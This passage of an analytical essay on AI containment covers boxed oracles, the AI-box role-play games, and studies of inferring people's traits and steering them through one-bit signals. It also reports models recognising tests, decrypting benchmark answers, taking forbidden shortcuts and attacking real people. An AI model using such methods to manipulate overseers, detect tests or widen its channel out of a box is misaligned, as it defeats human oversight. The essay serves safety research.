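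Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalizes memory more heavily. A model that follows events outside the room during an episode should need more cells than one that follows only the room. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually plan only with models in which its effects on the outside world cannot change its current reward.

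The proof assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is closed and that nobody tampers with the computer. It also assumes that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers, which makes the algorithm far too demanding to run. Finally, it assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to interfere outside the room needs more memory than the true one. In support of this last assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that successful programs on a public leaderboard for game-like tasks used more memory when their environments were larger. This suggests that larger systems generally take more memory to model, but it is weak evidence about models of a room and the world around it.

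The theorem also covers only what happens eventually. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that it earns nothing after the door opens well before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans, but they acknowledge that this part is informal. Their expectation is plausible, since a human mentor could demonstrate the rule in early episodes, but a machine trained on human text would already know a good deal about the outside world.

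Even an unambitious BoMAI could gain by manipulating the operator in the room. Its reward depends on whether its answer convinces the operator, so it has a reason to be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this very dangerous, because people could discover the faults later and improve their methods, for example by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the last proposal. They also discuss blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. It could cause that damage only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

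For the dementia laboratory, "not very dangerous" would still include a convincing argument for a drug that harms patients. The sealed room removes the machine's reason to want the monitors, because any benefit from them would come too late to affect its reward. This protection would require the overseers to score each answer before they left the room. They couldn't wait for a drug trial, so they would be rewarding the machine for answers that looked right.

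### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a more ambitious way of removing the motive, a "non-agentic" system called Scientist AI that helps researchers understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present the latest version of the theory in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They observe that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They want to train the boxed machine so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

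The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If a company's website calls a drug safe, the data record that the company made this claim on a certain date, and the predictor must estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Bengio and colleagues hope that this training will lead the predictor to explain human goals and lies rather than imitate them, as ordinary language models learn to do.

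They also require training to be consequence-invariant, which means that developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select a version because of what its published predictions caused. This rules out some practices that look harmless. If developers trained several versions to forecast the 26 companies' profits, published the forecasts and kept the most accurate one, they would unintentionally select for influence, because they would favour a version that forecasts 10.5 for the company that would otherwise have made 6.

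The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own predictions because it treats publishing a prediction like any other event. When several predictions would each come true if published, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. Another safeguard withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the risk of harm by more than a set amount.

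That safeguard would fail if the predictor consistently underestimated harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training data equally well, before training makes any of them more likely than the others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this fraction. If one in a billion predictors were dangerous and training made them a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

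Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan needs many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. Their argument is reasonable for a long campaign. If a plan required 30 evenly balanced choices to go a particular way, a predictor without any plan would produce them about once in a billion tries. But the argument covers only harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance. When the dementia laboratory asks whether compound A is better than compound B and the true odds are nearly even, a predictor without any plan might favour B half the time, so the bound does not protect the laboratory against a single slanted answer.

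Bengio and colleagues specify what the system for separating facts from claims must do, but they haven't provided a finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that a predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words, and they leave deployments with several interacting predictors to future work. The example of two oracles with five bits each is a good reason to study such deployments before anyone relies on them.

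In September 2026 LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will initially be used to monitor other AI systems, estimate whether an action would cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it.

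In that job, Scientist AI would be close to a yes/no oracle, since it would either allow an action or block it. But its answers would mostly go to software that follows a fixed rule, so it would have fewer opportunities to win trust through conversation. People would still set the threshold, and a long record of good decisions might persuade them to raise it.

### What no program can decide

A different kind of result seems to make this analysis pointless. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no program can always determine correctly whether another program will harm people. Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

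A perfect harm checker can't exist, because we could use it to solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. For any harmless program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that has to give the right answer for every possible program, and a laboratory needs to know about only one. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "no" and then stops will always stop, even though no method works for all programs. Engineers can also choose to run only a design they can prove things about. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "I don't know", or a timer that guarantees the machine stops by switching it off after an hour.

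The result is even less relevant to a yes/no box. The overseers already know that the machine will light one of a few lamps. They need to predict what they themselves will do after seeing the light and whether that will cause harm, which would be hard even if the halting problem were solvable. So the theorem rules out one very general kind of guarantee, but it is almost no evidence that a particular oracle is dangerous.

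*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) proves a different kind of limit. It considers an AI that advises a defender when an attacker can read the same advice. In one example, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one of them. If only one player searches the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets ½. Without advice, each player averages ½. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's average rises to ¾, but if the attacker reads the advice too, each player gets ½ again.

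Their main theorem covers a broad class of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It shows that if public advice always lets the defender work out the best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing power can use the same advice to work out the best response. An honest oracle's answers can therefore help attackers. The theorem doesn't show that an oracle would manipulate anyone, and it applies whether or not the oracle is boxed.

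Mattsson and colleagues also ask whether the kind of oracle they assume could be built. They doubt that it would stay unique, since building one would suggest that others are possible, and they ask why such a capable AI wouldn't act in the world or try to change its containment. Bengio and colleagues have at least a partial answer to the last question for an oracle trained like Scientist AI, since nothing in its training would have rewarded it for doing so.

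They also remark that an oracle that knows more than the defender might mislead both players if it expected this to benefit the defender in the long run. Wanting to help people can therefore give an oracle a reason to manipulate them. The dementia laboratory's machine, for example, might care only about the patients and judge compound A slightly better. It might still answer no because it expects compound B to get it connected to the monitors, where it could save more lives.

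## Role-played attempts to talk a way out of the box

Armstrong and O'Rourke's model assumed that an oracle could always get itself released. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing whether people could be talked into releasing a boxed AI. Supporters of boxes kept telling him they would refuse to open one whatever the machine said, so he offered to play the machine himself. He and a challenger, the gatekeeper, would type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him.

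Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let Yudkowsky out. The only rules they had agreed on were the minimum time and keeping the conversation secret. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set of rules for later games. The AI player may lie, but can't offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may ignore every argument or drop out of character. The AI player also decides the facts of the imaginary world, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has supplied one.

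Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because readers who saw how a gatekeeper had lost would say that they wouldn't have fallen for it. Readers probably would say that, but the secrecy also stops anyone else from looking for flaws in the games.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three more games. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In total, he won three of his five games.

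He won both games with small stakes but only one of the three with large stakes, so perhaps gatekeepers resist better when losing would cost them more. But even if the stakes made no difference, three wins spread at random over the five games would include both small-stakes games 30% of the time.

### Other players

Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. According to LessWrong, he approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit, and many but not all of them released him.

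In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a forum member called Tuxedage reported beating SoundLogic, who had won all his previous games as gatekeeper. SoundLogic paid $20 to play and another $40 for losing. Before the game, he put his chance of losing at 1%, then raised it to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. A gatekeeper who had previously defeated Tuxedage read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

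Tuxedage accepted the two highest bids for another game to find out whether he had won by skill or luck. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that he lost both games. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total for letting him out. One game took two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, and the other took five hours and 17,000 words. Tuxedage had then won one of the four games he described playing as the AI.

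In the shorter of those two games, the gatekeeper, Alexei, insisted on deciding the facts of the imaginary world himself. He later thought he would have lost under the usual rules. A similar problem arose in a game in which lessdazed bet 50 of the forum's reputation points against another member. The AI stayed in the box, but the players halved the bet because the outcome had depended on story details they hadn't settled. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* reports another loss for the AI player.

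In early 2024 a gatekeeper called datawitch wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. She had been certain she couldn't lose to someone of roughly equal ability, but she gave in after about four hours. The players had no money at stake, and they lived together, so the AI player knew her well.

In October 2025 a language model played the boxed AI in an informal recreation of the game. Its instructions mentioned the original experiment, and it began by reasoning that someone was asking it to play a role. Such a run can show how well a model plays the part, but it is poor evidence of what a model would do if it really wanted to get out.

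### What the games show

In a mailing-list message of July 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to refute people who couldn't imagine anything a machine might say to make them release it. The games do this fairly well, since SoundLogic and datawitch were both nearly certain they would win and both lost to human opponents. Their losses suggest that when people can't think of an argument that would persuade them, this is only weak evidence that no such argument exists.

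However, the gatekeepers always knew that nothing dangerous would come out of the box. Several people who commented on datawitch's account thought this made the game worthless. She replied that the AI player also had a much harder job than a real superintelligence, with only a few hours and ordinary human abilities. Both points are fair, and nobody knows how far they offset each other. The money may also have mattered less than it seems, because Tuxedage gave his winnings from SoundLogic to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work on the dangers of AI. A gatekeeper who worried about those dangers might not have minded losing $40 to the institute.

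We can't estimate from these games how often people would open the box. Three of Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers let him out, and even with a random sample, that result would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was far from random, because he chose his first opponents for their confidence and his later ones for their money.

People are also more likely to report some results than others. One of datawitch's readers had won as gatekeeper and suspected that others who "predictably" won never mentioned it. If the AI player won five of 100 games, and people reported all five but only a tenth of the gatekeepers' 95 wins, the AI player would appear to have won about a third of the time. Another reader offered to stake $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk him into opening the box. That would be a good bet for any AI player with more than a one-in-eleven chance of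 success, but the reader predicted nobody would take it.

Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a games forum, a member called Arenamontanus defended Yudkowsky's sincerity but wanted somebody to repeat the experiment properly and publish it. A colleague had given Arenamontanus a good counterexample: real prisoners presumably often argue for their release but seldom get it that way. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, however, decides alone, without a prison's system of checks and penalties. Another member added that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without holding the keys.

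Barring the people who talk to the AI from releasing it would probably defeat most of the AI players in these games, but it would help much less against a machine like the one in the dementia laboratory, which never asks anyone to let it out.

### What the players already had

The AI player in these games already wants to get out, because that is how he wins, and already understands people, because he is human. Tuxedage also researched SoundLogic's personality and opinions before their game. The games therefore can't show whether a machine could learn enough about its overseers from their questions to manipulate them.

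Colin Hales noticed this gap within days of the second game. In *RE: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he doubted that a machine could come to understand people by reasoning alone, any more than somebody could learn the piano by correspondence without ever hearing one. He wrote that a machine that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but pointed out that some people would want to train a machine with outside exposure and then box it. Anyone who boxed a present-day language model would be doing this, so Hales's objection now applies only to machines that designers have deliberately kept ignorant of people.

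The channel is a bigger difference. Tuxedage could plead, tell a story or change the subject, while the dementia laboratory's machine could only answer 20 yes/no questions a day. If Tuxedage typed half of the 13,000 words in his game with Alexei, he sent about 32,500 bits, assuming five letters a word and roughly one bit a letter. The machine would need almost four and a half years to send as many.

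*The AGI Containment Problem* concluded from the games that overseers shouldn't hold two-way conversations with an untrusted machine above some level of intelligence. This sensible lesson is a reason to adopt something like the yes/no rule rather than evidence against it.

An economics experiment suggests how much the communication channel can matter. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, mostly against the language model GPT-5.2. In one condition, the players couldn't communicate, so the model could influence its partner only through its choice between two moves, much as an oracle chooses between two lamps. In other conditions, they could chat freely. Whether people cooperated with the model depended mainly on communication, and a single exchange before play was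 enough. The model wasn't trying to escape, but the result is a good reason not to assume that persuasion that works in conversation would also work through a choice of lamps.

The games are too hard for the AI player in one respect. Under Yudkowsky's rules, he wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly releases him. He doesn't win if the gatekeeper gives him limited internet access or accepts a blueprint for a machine that could obviously set him free. In the dementia laboratory, the machine would succeed if it were connected to the patients' monitors, but under these rules the gatekeeper could make that connection and still collect the money.

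The gatekeepers also needed nothing from the AI, so they could refuse everything for two hours without losing anything. A laboratory that did the same might miss a treatment for dementia. A commenter on *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* observed that locking an AI up is easy, and that the hard part is getting useful information out of it safely.

### A yes/no version

An experiment on the yes/no rule would need overseers who benefit from the oracle's answers and can lose something by trusting it. Suppose groups of three overseers each make 60 decisions for real money, such as which of two drugs did better in a past trial. They type questions in their own words to an oracle player, who has the correct answers and can reply only by lighting a green or red lamp. With those answers, an ordinary person knows far more than the overseers on this subject. A computer shows each reply after the same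 delay, so the player can't use timing to send a message.

The overseers can check 40 of the answers before acting on them, but they find out whether the other 20 were correct only when the experiment ends. After every ten decisions they vote on whether to widen the channel, first to numbers, then to single sentences and finally to free chat. Half of the oracle players are honest and get a share of what the overseers earn. The other half are hostile, and a hostile player takes most of the group's money if the group opens free chat. The overseers know that both kinds of player exist, but not which kind they have.

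The difference between groups with a hostile player and groups with an honest one matters more than the total number that open free chat. If groups with a hostile player open it more often, the hostile players must be influencing them through one-bit answers. If they open it much less often, the overseers can somehow tell hostile players from honest ones. Equal rates of, for example, 50% would be a bad result for boxing, because hostile players would get a wider channel half the time just by passing for honest ones.

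The experimenters would need about 90 groups of each kind, or 540 overseers altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 30%. That is a lot of people, but Anwar and Georgalos recruited 234 for their experiment.

To test whether information leaking in through the questions helps the hostile players, the experimenters could hide the overseers' words from some of them. These players would see only a code for each question and its correct answer. If they did as well as the players who read the full questions, what the questions revealed about the overseers would have made little difference. Even players who saw only codes would know a great deal about people in general, so we would learn more from the experiment about a boxed language model than about a machine that had learned only physics and chemistry.

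Language models could also play the oracle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that they would play it well in free chat, though not necessarily when they can only signal with a lamp. If people or present models could manipulate overseers one bit at a time, a superintelligence almost certainly could too, but it might still succeed where they failed.

This version would also need less secrecy. Tuxedage refused to release his logs at any price, and datawitch wrote that she had said things she wouldn't want to see posted. A log of questions about drug trials, each answered with a green or red light, would embarrass almost nobody, so other researchers could check it for the flaws that may be hidden in the original games.

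None of the box games described here restricted the AI player to one-bit answers. In July 2002 Sandberg suggested adding a committee of gatekeepers and a story that gave them stronger reasons to keep the machine in. Yudkowsky's list of variants includes several kinds of committee, and a game the AI player can also win by tricking the gatekeepers into accepting a Trojan horse, with a third person as judge. That last variant is closest to the dementia laboratory's case, but the AI player could still talk freely.

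## Experiments on inferring people's traits and purposes from sparse signals

The box games left open whether a machine can learn about its overseers from their questions. Researchers have come closer to testing this in privacy studies, where a computer guesses facts about people from the traces they leave online. Developers have also noticed that language models often guess when a task is a test, which is a guess about why somebody gave them the task.

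### Facebook Likes

A Facebook Like is a very simple signal. The computer records a one if a user clicks the button for a book or a band, and a zero otherwise. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used these records to predict users' characteristics. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they started with a table of users' Likes covering about 55,000 things. Many columns in such a table overlap, because people who like one science-fiction novel tend to like others. The researchers used a technique called singular value decomposition, which uses these overlaps to condense the table, to reduce each user's ones and zeros to 100 scores. They then predicted each user's characteristics from the scores.

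Likes resemble an overseer's questions more than an oracle's answers, and together they can carry a lot of information. There are about 2¹⁰⁵⁰ ways to choose 100 things out of 55,000, so a user's 100 Likes could reveal up to 1,050 bits, slightly more than the 940-bit maximum for a 200-letter question.

Such signals contain very little information about any one trait. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. Their predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43. At that correlation, someone guessing which of two people earned more would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding facts such as age and education raised the correlation only to 0.49.

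Personality is about as hard to predict. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, who pooled studies that predicted five personality traits from people's activity on social media. The correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. If two quantities follow normal distributions and have a correlation of r, the mutual information between them is

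I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

For extraversion this comes to about an eighth of a bit, and for all five traits together about half a bit, assuming the traits are independent. The true figure may be higher, because researchers usually check such predictions against self-report questionnaires, which contain errors of their own.

An advertiser with millions of customers can profit a lot from half a bit of information, because it only needs to be right slightly more often than chance. Half a bit would be much less useful to the machine in the dementia laboratory, which has to steer a few specific people through a few decisions.

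These studies are old and used much simpler methods than a language model, but one result comes close to an overseer's situation. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* reports that researchers used models they had trained on Likes to predict people's age, gender, religion and political views from their search queries. Like an overseer, someone typing a search query is asking a machine a question to get an answer and doesn't intend to describe themselves.

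### Eleven comments each

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how much language models can infer from ordinary writing. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, about eleven each, and asked nine models to guess each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. In an example they invented, somebody complains about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers there use that manoeuvre.

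GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%, although there were only 40 incomes to guess. Its 86% on location is more impressive than its score on sex, because it could have named any place in the world. Larger models did better: the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% right, and the largest got 66%.

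Staab and his colleagues inferred the Reddit users' ages, incomes and other attributes by reading their comments, with help from search engines and the names of the forums. The users did not supply this information themselves, so the accuracy figures measure how often a model agreed with careful human readers. The readers were confident enough to record only 1,066 of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 users). The researchers could not check whether GPT-4 could infer the rest, about three quarters of the total. The 85.5% accuracy figure is therefore too high as an estimate of what a model can learn about a typical stranger, especially since the comments came from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The test also could not have detected a model that could infer more than people can.

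The models were certainly quicker. The readers spent about 112 hours on the labels, and Staab and colleagues estimated that a model needs 240 times less time and 100 times less money. It also worked without the forum names, which sometimes gave the answer away. (Somebody who posts in a forum called Houston probably lives there.)

A laboratory might try to remove identifying details from its questions before the machine sees them. The researchers tested a similar precaution by running the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, organizations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. The tool helped most when people had stated a fact outright. On the attributes that human readers had found easiest, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. On the hardest, it fell only from 69% to 62%, but fewer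 than 25 of the labels were that hard, so the exact size of that drop is unreliable.

In the dementia laboratory, such a tool would delete the March deadline and the name of the hospital. It would probably leave the word "paracetamol", which suggests a writer from outside the United States, since Americans call the drug acetaminophen. Drexler's plan to translate each question into a formal specification would remove much more, because the machine would never receive the overseer's words.

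Staab and colleagues also built a chatbot that pretended to make friendly conversation while trying to learn its users' location, age and sex. For ethical reasons, they tested it on simulated users, with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and the users. Over 224 conversations, it was right 59.2% of the time overall. It got sex right 67.9% of the time, not very far above the 50% expected from guessing. A yes/no oracle couldn't use this method, because it can't ask questions.

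### Putting a name to the writer

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify a person, which goes further than inferring their age, city or job. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%) and wrongly named 25, so 90% of its guesses were right. It mostly declined to guess in the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

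In a second test, the agent read interviews in which scientists had described their research to an AI interviewer. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some details removed to protect the participants. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. They could check only by comparing the transcripts with the scientists' public profiles, so they couldn't be certain of that number.

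To find out how much the language model contributed, Lermen and colleagues divided the task into four steps. A model extracts revealing facts from a person's posts, a search finds the most similar profiles in a large collection, a model reasons about which is the best match, and a confidence score decides whether to name anyone. They set the threshold so that 99% of the names would be right. An adaptation of an older method, which had once matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, linked only 0.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. The new method linked 4.4% without the reasoning step and 45.1% with it. Because the text was the same each time, this is fairly direct evidence for the argument's second claim, that a more capable reasoner can get more out of the information it receives.

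The results were much worse when the writing revealed less. When the researchers also tried to match people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, they found only 2.8% of the matches at 99% precision, and the older method found none. Questions about ethics committees and funding reviews reveal more about a chemist than questions about whether a molecule dissolves in water, which probably reveal even less than opinions about films do.

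Lermen and colleagues warn that people who link their accounts in public are easier to identify than people who want to stay hidden, so 67% is probably too high for the average anonymous writer. A boxed machine would also have no search engine and would have to rely on what it remembered from training. But its task would be far easier, because it would only need to tell 30 members of staff apart and would see each of them write repeatedly.

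The researchers don't think their models found any clues that a skilled investigator would have missed. The models used the same clues and made them easy to follow up. A superintelligence might find clues that no investigator knows about, but these experiments don't provide evidence of that.

### Recognizing a test

An overseer's question can also reveal its purpose. Knowing the purpose may be more useful to a manipulative machine than knowing the overseer's age or name, because it helps the machine guess which answers nobody can check. Suppose the overseers ask whether aspirin blocks a certain enzyme, and every pharmacology textbook says it does. Because the overseers could easily look this up, the machine can be almost sure that the question is a test.

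Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, from its input, that it is probably being tested. It is the best-documented case of current models inferring the purpose behind a request. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an unusually clear example from BrowseComp, a test of how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and then decrypted the answers. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

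The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that what AI systems are doing is becoming harder to track. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

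This means that the possibility of a test came up in the model's reasoning in nearly every run. But every run was a test, so the result doesn't show that the model could tell tests from real work. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would have scored 100%. To measure detection, researchers also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. Suppose it handles equal numbers of tests and real tasks. If it suspected a test in 96% of the tests and 5% of the real tasks, its suspicion would be right 95% of the time. If it suspected a test in 90% of the real tasks instead, its suspicion would be right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

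False alarms of this kind do happen. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, giving invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's statement that it is probably in a test may therefore reveal very little about what it can detect.

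A model can also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos 5.2 does act on it, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report how the choices changed, or by how much. This is a serious omission, because nobody can correct a test result for evaluation awareness without knowing whether the awareness made the model look better or worse.

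*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to impress its examiners. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often stated the wrong purpose also had some of the largest gaps between tests and real use. Current models therefore seem better at suspecting that they are being tested than at working out what the test is for.

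*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line at the start, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the previous version of the model, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The line both announces a test and hints at what it measures. Hsu and Arnesen found that the second kind of information mattered, so this result need not conflict with theirs. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. If the result holds up, one sentence about a task's purpose was enough to prevent most of the model's shortcuts.

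Overseers who want to test an oracle should therefore make their test questions look like their working ones. A good way to do this is Armstrong's suggestion of choosing which answers to check only after the machine has given them, so that the wording of a question can't reveal whether its answer will be checked. However, the tests described above gave the models many more clues than a yes/no question would, since an agent working through a long task sees files, tools and instructions, any of which might look artificial.

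### What the machines knew beforehand

A laboratory that boxed a present-day language model would be wise to assume that the argument's first two claims are true of it, at least for ordinary facts. The model could probably infer from a few weeks of questions roughly where the overseers work, who tends to type in the afternoon, and which questions are tests. Researchers have also studied whether knowing such things would make a model more persuasive.

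These experiments are much weaker evidence about a machine that has never seen human data, because every system in them relied on such data. A reader can connect a remark about a hook turn to Melbourne only if they know how people drive there. A machine trained only on physics and chemistry could perhaps infer that the writer travels regularly and dislikes waiting. Claude Opus 4.6 could recognize BrowseComp only because it knew that people write tests for AI models. The agent that identified the Hacker News users could search the whole web.

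The work on Likes used singular value decomposition, which can condense a table of ones and zeros regardless of what its columns mean. But to predict a trait from the resulting scores, researchers need a large group of people whose traits they already know. Similarly, a machine without human data could sort a few thousand questions into groups that seemed to come from different people, but it couldn't tell that one of these people was anxious and another ambitious, because it would have no examples of such people to compare them with.

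The machine might not need labels for its overseers' traits, however. If one overseer always rephrases a question after a red light and another moves on, the machine can use this difference without having a word for it. Researchers could study this ability cheaply. They could take the comments of 30 Reddit users, replace each distinct word with its own made-up word throughout, and ask a model to sort the comments by writer. The model could no longer use most of what it knows about people and places, but habits such as sentence length or a fondness for certain words would remain. It could probably still tell some of the writers apart, but not where they lived.

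## Experiments on steering people and winning their trust

A boxed language model could probably learn a lot about its overseers from their questions. The argument's third claim is that it could use this knowledge to choose answers that win their trust and steer their decisions. Experiments with tens of thousands of participants have tested how machines influence people, but in most of them the machine could write any text. A few limited the machine to signals about as simple as a coloured lamp's, and these are the best evidence about a yes/no oracle.

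### Steering with smiling faces

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had people choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. A smiling face after a choice meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. Before each choice, a program called the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make the target pay every time.

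The researchers first trained a neural network to predict what a person would do next, using the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The adversary then practised against this network, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. Finally, it played against 157 new people, using the network to keep track of what each was likely to do.

These people chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. Simulations suggest that the adversary rewarded the target when the player was likely to choose it, and rewarded the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. For example, some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it, so they never saw it.

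A smiling or sad face carries at most one bit, like a green or red light. Over 100 choices, the player therefore receives no more information than the dementia laboratory would get from its machine in five days.

However, each adversary did well only against the kind of opponent it had trained on. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns which option gives the most reward. This adversary got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on that network also did poorly against the algorithm, at 55%. This poor transfer supports the designers who want to keep a boxed machine ignorant of people. It also suggests that a machine with enough data about people wouldn't need many bits to steer them.

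In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared and got no information about how the current player was doing. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had put more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people make more mistakes, but had spread them out enough that players didn't become alert. The effect is modest, but it shows that general knowledge of people can help a machine that never sees their reactions. An oracle that answers a fixed list of questions is in roughly that position.

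The third task is closest to the dementia laboratory's case. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends some to a trustee. The experimenters triple what the investor sends, and the trustee returns none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum. That gives the trustee five options a round, or about 23 bits over the game. Dezfouli and his colleagues trained an adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible, then had 209 people invest with it. The adversary made generous repayments at first, especially to people who had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

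This adversary learned to build trust without being programmed to, because people invest more after a generous repayment and its score was the total over all ten rounds. The researchers also trained an adversary to make both players' earnings equal, and it succeeded too, so the method can serve different goals.

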